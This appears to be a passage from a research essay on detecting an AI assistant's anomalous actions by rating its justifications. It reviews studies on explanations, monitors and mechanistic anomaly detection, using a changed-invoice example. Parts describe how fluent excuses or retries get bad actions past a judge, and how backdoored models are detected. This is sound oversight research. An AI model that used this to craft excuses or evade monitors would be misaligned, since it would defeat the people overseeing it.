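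Palod and colleagues concluded that only the arguments for and against made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But by these figures, people who read the full reasoning did at least as well. They accepted more answers overall, and nearly all the extra ones were right. The groups were small, and even the gap between 0.16 and 0.57 could be due to chance.

Participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. When they found the full reasoning unhelpful, they accepted only 35.6% of the answers, and 66.7% of their judgments were correct. When they found it helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers, and 55.8% of their judgments were correct. Poor explanations made people suspicious, and the suspicion was often justified, as it must be for an implausible explanation to work as an alarm.

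The signal was weak, though. The published percentages imply that people found the reasoning unhelpful for about 49% of wrong answers and 38% of right ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. For arguments written afterwards to defend the answer, the ratio was about 1.1, which is almost useless. Those arguments resemble what an assistant would write if it chose a payment and then defended it. People also gave these ratings after deciding whether the answer was right, so they may have called some explanations unhelpful because they had rejected the answer.

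Opposing arguments had less encouraging results in the study by Palta and colleagues. When people read both sides, their ratings of wrong answers hardly changed, but their ratings of accepted answers fell by 0.75 on social questions and 0.65 on general ones. People could judge these everyday questions well without help, so an argument against the accepted answer mostly created needless doubt. The exam problems were too hard for most participants, so an objection could help them more. In an office, a critic like Bob in Christiano's two-player version would therefore be more useful for questions about changed account numbers than for questions about toner.

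People may benefit more from evidence they can check than from another argument. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking study in which participants had easy access to the source documents. Explanations did not increase over-reliance in that study, and participants often used the documents to spot persuasive but misleading explanations.

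### Judging the action before the reason

If the judge sees the payment and its reason together, a fluent reason can influence how doubtful the payment seems. This effect can be stronger when the two are merged into one response. Cai, Wang and colleagues found that explanations raised six open models' ratings of wrong answers by 20 to 23 points out of 100 when the answer and explanation were merged, compared with about 14 when they were separate. An assistant should therefore at least put the proposed payment and the reason in separate fields.

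A judge could instead rate the payment alone, with access to the supplier's file and the phone log, and record that rating before reading the reason. This would preserve suspicions that a plausible explanation might otherwise remove, but it would also preserve more false alarms. In JUPE, judges who saw no explanation rejected 42.4% of wrong answers and 23.3% of right ones.

In the test of extra instructions, the judge was told to work out its own answer first. But it could already see the explanation, and it had to reply with only a letter for its verdict, so it had nowhere to write down its own answer. The small improvement in that test is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if the judge gave a rating before seeing the explanation.

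In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues reported that "cognitive forcing functions", which push people to think for themselves before accepting an AI's advice, can reduce over-reliance. Hong and Roth had judges predict a model's next answer before and after reading its explanation. The weaker of their two model judges gained about 30 points from the explanations, twice as much as the stronger one. Explanations can therefore help a judge that knows little, but these judges were predicting what the model would do, not assessing whether it should do it.

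The judge needs to read the reason as well as see the payment. A sensible judge who saw only the payment would doubt any that went to a new account, whether or not the manager had confirmed the change. The reason may point to information that shows whether the manager did.

The office could let a poor reason lower the judge's first rating, but let a good reason raise it only if the judge confirmed a fact it mentioned. "They've moved to a new bank, so I updated our records" wouldn't be enough on its own to release the payment, however sensible it sounded. This rule would delay some legitimate payments whose reasons can't be checked, and none of these experiments tested it. To compare it with the ordinary arrangement, the office could give one group of judges the payment and reason together, give another group the payment first, and calculate d′ and c for each group.

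## Detectors that treat a poor explanation as a warning

The judge's rating of one reason means little until the office knows how the judge usually rates this assistant's reasons. The full check therefore starts with ordinary actions. Suppose the office picks 999 past actions that the manager has confirmed as her own and that the assistant did not train on. The assistant predicts several justifications for each one, the judge rates them, and the system stores the average rating for each action. When a new situation arises, the check runs as follows:

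1. The assistant predicts the action.
2. It writes several justifications, each a separate sample of what it predicts the manager would say.
3. The judge rates each justification, and the system averages the ratings.
4. The system counts how many of the reference actions had an average that low or lower, and calculates *p* = (1 + that number) / (1 + the number of reference actions).
5. If *p* is at or below a chosen threshold, the system holds the action and asks the manager.

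If only four of the 999 reference actions scored as badly as the payment to the new account, *p* is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. With a threshold of 0.5%, the system would hold the payment. As long as new ordinary actions are of the same kind as the reference actions, no more than about 0.5% of them will cause a false alarm, however strict or lenient the judge is. This guarantee comes from a branch of statistics called conformal prediction. It limits false alarms but doesn't ensure that the system catches anomalies. A judge who rated reasons at random would cause no more false alarms than this, but would catch only about 0.5% of the bad payments.

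The guarantee fails when the new action differs in kind from the reference actions. If the reference set consists mostly of toner orders and routine invoices, legitimate payments to new accounts may score worse than nearly all of it. The office would do better to compare them with earlier payments to new accounts. It needs at least 19 of those for a threshold of 5%, and 199 for a threshold of 0.5%, because the smallest possible *p* is 1/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of reference actions.

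Writing several justifications can make a bad payment easier to excuse, as retries do, depending on how the system combines the ratings. Suppose again that the judge has a 30% chance of accepting each reason for a bad payment, independently of the others. If one acceptable reason out of five were enough, 83% of bad payments would get through, compared with only 16% if the judge had to accept at least three. Averaging the ratings works more like requiring three, since one good excuse can't make up for four poor ones.

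### Disagreement and guessing the action

One variant measures how much the justifications disagree. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the usual procedure for answers, which is to take several answers to the same question, measure how similar each pair is in meaning, and average the results. The same procedure would work for reasons. An assistant that explains the same prediction by citing the due date, then a phone call, then a new bank is probably guessing, though its individual sentences may not show this. Mayne and colleagues note that a faithful explanation would mention the model's uncertainty about its answer, and that they never saw an explanation that did.

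Measuring disagreement doesn't require a judge, so there is no judge for a fluent excuse to mislead. But people often have several good reasons for the same action. The manager might order toner because it is running low, because it is on offer, or because she is ordering paper anyway, and the variant would treat this variety as a warning.

Agreement among a model's answers can also be misleading. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested ways to detect the mistakes of a language model that runs on the user's own device. It scored them by AUROC, which here is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The model's stated confidence averaged about 99% and scored only 0.53 on trivia and 0.52 on school mathematics, while agreement among five answers scored about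 0.79 on the mathematics. But *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found agreement a poor substitute for stated confidence in the two models it tested, because separate attempts often repeated the same error.

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) looked at whether AI agents took the same steps each time they attempted a task. Agents that behaved consistently were right more often, partly because easy tasks produce both consistency and success. On easy tasks alone, Gemini was still 16.5 percentage points more accurate when it behaved consistently, but consistency made no difference for Claude, which got nearly all of them right. When an agent consistently gave an answer marked wrong, about 30% of those answers were right but worded differently, and the rest were real mistakes. An assistant that has learned to pay whatever account is on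 the invoice could likewise make the same bad payment every time and always give the due date as its reason.

The other variant hides the action and asks a judge to guess it from the reason. If the assistant proposes paying the new account but predicts that the manager would say, "I always ring the supplier first," the judge will guess that she rang, and the mismatch triggers a warning. The office would have to remove phrases that reveal the action, such as "so I paid it there". *Recon* used a similar test to filter reasons for people's remarks. This test is weak as an alarm because any reason written to fit the action will pass.

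A more demanding version would give the judge the manager's records and ask what the manager would do if the reason were true. If the judge knew her and was told that the invoice is due today and has a new account number, the judge would guess that she would ring the supplier. The test would then compare the assistant's prediction of her behaviour with the judge's.

### Gilpin's reasonableness monitors

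Before language models could write fluent explanations, Leilani Gilpin, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed treating a missing explanation as a warning. In *Reasonableness Monitors* (2018), she suggested that each part of a complex machine should be able to explain the behaviour of the parts it works with in terms of their shared goal. If it can't, a part has failed, someone has subverted it, or communication between the parts has broken down.

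Gilpin and Kagal (2019), in *A Self-Monitoring Framework for Opaque Machines*, described a working monitor that reads a log of what a machine perceives or plans to do. It looks up the relevant concepts in ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, and applies a set of written rules. It labels the log as reasonable or unreasonable and builds an explanation from the rules that applied. For driving plans, the rules came from the Massachusetts driving manual.

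The driving test had 24 cases, covering every combination of four traffic light states (red, yellow, green or no light), three movements (going forward, turning or stopping) and the presence or absence of a pedestrian. The monitor judged all 24 correctly. It also correctly judged 82% of 100 scene descriptions, half of which were unreasonable. A short list of rules can cover 24 combinations, which makes the perfect driving score less impressive. Gilpin and Kagal make much the same point, and expect the monitor to be less accurate in a working vehicle, which needs more complicated rules.

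They also asked 100 people to rate how convincing 40 of the monitor's explanations were, half for verdicts of "reasonable" and half for "unreasonable". The average rating was 3.94 out of 5, so people found the explanations fairly convincing, but this doesn't show whether a less convincing explanation was a sign of a mistake.

In her doctoral thesis, *Anomaly detection through explanations* (2020), Gilpin put a monitor around each subsystem of a machine and added a program that combines their explanations into a tree of arguments when they conflict. She applied it to simulated driving anomalies and to wrong labels in data from semi-autonomous vehicles. *System-wide Monitoring Architectures with Explanations*, a workshop abstract on the same design, discusses how hard such monitors are to evaluate and recommends testing them on tasks that a person and a machine can complete together only if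 the explanations are good.

In these systems the monitor writes the explanation by following rules, so it can fail to produce one. A language model asked for a reason will nearly always write one, so the alarm has to depend on poor explanations, which are harder to recognise than missing ones.

For the changed invoice, a rule would also work better than the alarm. The rule could hold any payment to a new account unless the phone log shows a call to the supplier. This would stop the bad payment and release the confirmed one without anybody reading a justification. But somebody has to think of each rule in advance, so the alarm would be most useful for bad actions that nobody had foreseen.

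### Poor explanations and wrong answers

The best evidence that a poor explanation can reveal a mistake comes from models answering questions. Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, had language models answer questions about short texts and explain their answers. They then checked whether each explanation was true to the text and whether it supported the answer.

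An explanation can support the model's answer without being accurate, or the reverse. In one case, the model was asked how many chapters a Japanese artist's most famous comic had. It replied that the comic was *Seito Shokun!*, which had 64 chapters, so the answer was 64. The explanation supports the answer, but the number in the text was 24. In another case, the model correctly stated that George Atzerodt was born in 1835 and Andrew Johnson in 1808, then concluded that Atzerodt was older, a mistake anyone can see without reading the text.

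Ye and Durrett note that their test of support resembles plausibility, since it depends on whether a person would think the answer follows from the explanation. The figures below, calculated from their published percentages, show how often each fault accompanied the answers of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model.

| Questions and order | Explanation was false | Explanation didn't support the answer |
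|---|---|---|
| Invented facts, answer first | 92% of wrong answers, 12% of right ones | 8% of wrong answers, 2% of right ones |
| Invented facts, explanation first | 42% of wrong, 16% of right | 55% of wrong, 21% of right |
| Encyclopedia-style texts, answer first | 59% of wrong, 7% of right | 34% of wrong, 4% of right |
| Encyclopedia-style texts, explanation first | 51% of wrong, 2% of right | 20% of wrong, 2% of right |

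Both faults were much more common with wrong answers. In three of the four tests, checking the facts caught far more mistakes than checking whether the explanation supported the answer. When the model wrote its explanation after answering a question about invented facts, a judge who checked only for support would have missed 92% of the wrong answers.

This favours giving the judge the phone log over asking it to judge plausibility more finely. Having the log also changes the effect of retries. On the invented facts, Ye and Durrett went through the model's five most probable answers in order and took the first with a true explanation, which raised accuracy from 52.4% to 74.8%. Retrying helped because the program checked each explanation against the text, so more persuasive wording would have made no difference.

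Checking facts is harder when the text is less simple. For a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Ye and Durrett instead counted how many of the explanation's words appeared in the original text. A correction based on the model's probabilities alone reached 65.4% accuracy. Including the word count raised this to 68.5%, so it added information that the probabilities lacked, though Ye and Durrett call word overlap a weak signal.

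### Confidence from several explanations

Asking a model for a confidence rating on its own explanation doesn't work well. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the stated confidence was almost always 100%. Indirect measures of confidence worked better, and were higher for explanations of right answers than for explanations of wrong ones on all five datasets.

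Becker and Soatto (2024), in *Cycles of Thought*, came closest to the algorithm at the start of this section. Their method samples several explanations before settling on an answer. The same model estimates how well each explanation follows from the question, and the system turns these estimates into weights that add up to 1. The model then reads each explanation in turn and gives a probability for each possible answer. The final confidence is a weighted average:

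Confidence in an answer = the sum, over all the explanations, of weight × P(answer | question, explanation)

Suppose the assistant writes two explanations of how the manager would handle the changed invoice. Under a sensible one, with a weight of 0.8, the manager has a 10% chance of paying the new account. Under a careless one, with a weight of 0.2, the chance is 95%. Confidence in the payment is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 95%, or 27%, so the assistant shouldn't make it.

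Becker and Soatto tried the method with five explanations per question on multiple-choice tests of common sense, common misconceptions, medicine, law and physics. With GPT-4-turbo, it had an average AUROC of 0.859 for telling right answers from wrong ones, compared with 0.801 for agreement among sampled answers and 0.797 for the model's own probabilities. With the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo, its advantage over agreement was only about 0.01. The method did worse than some simpler ones on short questions.

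Most of this improvement came from the answers that the explanations led to, rather than from weighting the explanations by plausibility. Using those answers is closer to guessing the action than to rating the reason. When Becker and Soatto gave every explanation from GPT-3.5-turbo equal weight, the AUROC averaged over the five tests was 0.805, compared with 0.811 for the full method. A related measure, the model's accuracy when it answers only the questions it is surest about, improved a little more, from 0.774 with equal weights to 0.790 with the full method.

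They also found that a model assigned almost the same probability to the text of explanations for right and wrong answers, so this probability was a poor guide. Estimating whether an explanation followed from the question identified a group of bad explanations but missed others. An office should therefore not score an explanation's plausibility by how likely the assistant was to write it.

### Later work on current models

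More recently, Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on explanations alone in *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*. They had GPT-5, o3, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro label what teachers were doing in transcripts of mathematics lessons, such as restating a pupil's answer or pressing for a reason, and give a short explanation with each label. They converted 30,300 explanations into word counts, giving rarer words extra weight, and trained simple classifiers to predict whether each label matched the human experts' label.

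The best classifier was right 81.1% of the time on explanations it had not seen. Its published recall was 85.4%, but it is unclear whether this refers to right or wrong labels. The paper's discussion of recall implies right labels, in which case the classifier flagged about 76% of the wrong labels and 15% of the right ones, a likelihood ratio of about 5. The abstract suggests wrong labels, which would make the ratio about 3.6. Either ratio would be useful when mistakes are common, but at the rates in the office example, most flags would be false alarms.

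Explanations of wrong labels tended to be longer and contain more words such as "might" and "could", while explanations of correct labels contained more words such as "because". People in the choice blindness studies gave no such signs when they explained a choice they hadn't made. Wording may therefore be a better warning sign in models' explanations than in people's, at least on this task.

The classifier learned from thousands of mistakes that experts had already marked, an advantage the alarm lacks. It may also have learned which labels the models often get wrong, because the explanation usually reveals the label. Some of its performance did depend on the label. Separate classifiers for each label scored 0.86 for pressing for accuracy but only 0.48 for pressing for reasoning on F1, which combines the accuracy and completeness of a detector's positive verdicts. Mistakes by Claude 4.5 Sonnet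 were harder to detect than those by GPT-5 and o3. Ahtisham and colleagues warn that the difference between good and bad explanations may shrink as models become better writers.

*Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) found a warning sign that depends less on style. It compared the words that language models cited in their explanations with the words that a simple, transparent classifier relied on. When a model's prediction was wrong, its explanation more often mentioned words that pointed to a different answer. The due-date excuse similarly mentions the new account number, which is a reason to ring the supplier. A judge could look for such evidence in a justification even when it is presented as unimportant.

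### When explanations gave no warning

Explanations are much less revealing when the judge lacks the information needed to tell right answers from wrong ones. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 language models the answer choices to multiple-choice questions without the questions. The models still did better than chance. GPT-5, for example, answered 55.7% of school science questions correctly, where guessing would give about 25%.

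The researchers then had GPT-5 read the reasoning that three of the models had written. GPT-5 could tell which answer the model had chosen more than 90% of the time, but it did no better than chance at telling whether that answer was right. A detector that checks whether the action can be guessed from the reason would have passed nearly all of this reasoning, including the reasoning behind wrong answers.

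The models often tried to work out what the missing question was. On science questions where they did so, their guess matched the real question 83% of the time when they answered correctly and 9% of the time when they answered incorrectly. A judge who could see the question would have had a strong signal in the same text.

A model may also accept plausible mistakes too readily when it judges its own answers. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model read wrong answers attributed to another candidate and could then answer the question itself. It changed 99% of answers that had nothing to do with the question, 93% of wrong answers that were easy to reject, and 75% of the most plausible ones. The mistakes it kept were therefore mostly ones that a detector looking for implausibility would also struggle to catch.

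A thoughtful explanation doesn't mean that a model has good judgment, either. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models tried to identify which of several answers a teenager had written, then explained their mistakes after learning the truth. DeepSeek V4 wrote the most self-critical explanations, and thanked the user at the start of 108 of 114. When it judged the answers without being told who wrote them, it was the least accurate of the six and the most confident. The model wrote these explanations after learning it was wrong, so they are weak evidence of the reasons it would have given beforehand. But *Cross-Lingual Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models for Arabic Medical Tasks* (2026) asked for explanations along with the answers, and also concluded that explanations alone were not enough to show whether an answer was reliable.

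Other researchers tried to detect unfamiliar inputs with a different kind of explanation, feature attribution, which scores how much each pixel or word contributed to a model's output. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, describe a 2020 study by Julius Adebayo and colleagues, who found that models spread importance over out-of-distribution images much as they did over familiar ones. The attributions therefore couldn't identify the unfamiliar images.

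Chrysostomou and Aletras found a related problem with text. They expected attributions to become less faithful on unfamiliar reviews, but the usual faithfulness scores often rose. For a model trained on Yelp reviews, one attribution method scored 0.16 on other Yelp reviews and 0.23 on film reviews. Randomly chosen words also scored higher on the film reviews, 0.19 compared with 0.12, so the rise did not mean the explanations had improved. An alarm needs the same kind of baseline, because the judge's ratings may change in unfamiliar cases for reasons unrelated to the action.

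Those attributions are maps of words and pixels, not reasons a person would give for an action such as paying an invoice. The paper also reviews more encouraging earlier work on written explanations. Two studies found that models' explanations became less plausible on material unlike their training data. The alarm depends on the same thing happening when a model predicts a person's reasons.

### Signals that don't need an explanation

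The simplest alternative is to flag actions to which the assistant gives a low probability. This takes little computation, and a fluent excuse cannot prevent the flag. But in Schwager and colleagues' study of news readers, the probabilities barely differed between right and wrong predictions. An assistant that has learned to pay the account on the invoice will probably give the bad payment a high probability too. If the assistant is asked to state its confidence in words, its answer can also depend on how the request is phrased. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* found that rewording the request without changing its meaning could move an answer across the threshold for a decision.

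An office could also train several assistants separately and hold any action on which they disagree. In principle, this suits the invoice problem well, because some assistants might learn to pay the account on the invoice and others the account on file, so they would disagree about the changed invoice. But if the same rule were easier for all of them to learn, they would agree on the bad payment. Training them on different records or starting from different models would make this less likely, but would cost more.

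Mechanistic anomaly detection flags new cases in which a model's internal activity looks different from its activity on a trusted set of cases, where researchers know it behaves normally. Testing a detector requires a model that sometimes behaves abnormally for a known reason. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, trained language models to answer correctly when a question came with the name Alice, and to use a flawed rule when it came with the name Bob. The detector learned only from easy Alice questions and then had to pick out Bob cases among harder questions.

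Early results were excellent, with an average AUROC of 0.95, and close to 0.99 where the models had learned the two behaviours well. But the detector could have scored this well just by recognising the name. EleutherAI therefore replaced Alice and Bob with many different names and tested the detector on names that were not in its trusted set. Its best detector that checked cases as they arrived then averaged 0.87, while one that first processed a whole batch of unlabelled test cases averaged 0.94.

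The results were less consistent on a second model. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for “Quirky” Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) found that the best detectors that checked cases as they arrived averaged 0.85 on Mistral 7B but 0.76 on Llama 3.1 8B. The best arithmetic scores were near-perfect on both models. For questions about city populations, the best score was 0.99 on Mistral and 0.58 on Llama, although Llama had learned to behave differently for the two kinds of name. No detector worked well across all the models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues concluded that such methods might be useful where little was at stake, but needed improvement before more serious use.

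A newer method compares how outputs depend on the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) make many small random changes to the weights and record how each change affects the model's support for the new output and for a set of trusted outputs. If support for the new output rises and falls with support for a trusted one, the model is probably producing both in the same way. If it doesn't rise and fall with support for any trusted output, the detector flags the new output. The reasoning is that a hidden behaviour must rely mainly on weights that ordinary behaviour doesn't depend on, because otherwise it would have disrupted the ordinary behaviour and somebody would have noticed.

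They tested the detector mostly on backdoors, which are behaviours planted in a model that appear only in response to a trigger, such as a particular phrase. On language models, it had an AUROC of at least 0.98 for each type of backdoor, even in models trained to hide the signs that other detectors rely on. Keenan and colleagues also report early success with out-of-distribution images. But as with the Alice and Bob models, researchers had planted nearly all the anomalies, and natural mistakes may not be as easy to detect.

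The changed invoice shows why these detectors and the alarm might miss different things. If the assistant has always paid the account on the invoice, it pays the new account by its usual process, and a detector of unusual processing may not flag it. If the detector does react to the unfamiliar number, it will probably do so whether or not the manager has confirmed the change. A predicted justification could distinguish a confirmed change from an unconfirmed one. But if someone had planted a backdoor that sent money to a thief, the assistant might give a plausible justification for the payment, and unusual processing could be the only warning.

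None of these studies tested the alarm on a human-modeling agent. Most tested whether an answer was correct, whereas the alarm has to find actions that a particular person wouldn't take. A direct test would train an assistant on one person's actions and reasons, then give it unfamiliar situations in which that person had already said what they would do. Researchers could count the anomalies caught by the alarm, by the assistant's own probabilities and by a simple rule such as "flag every new account", with each method allowed the same number of flags. They could then combine the alarm with the other two methods to see whether reading the reasons catches anomalies the others miss.
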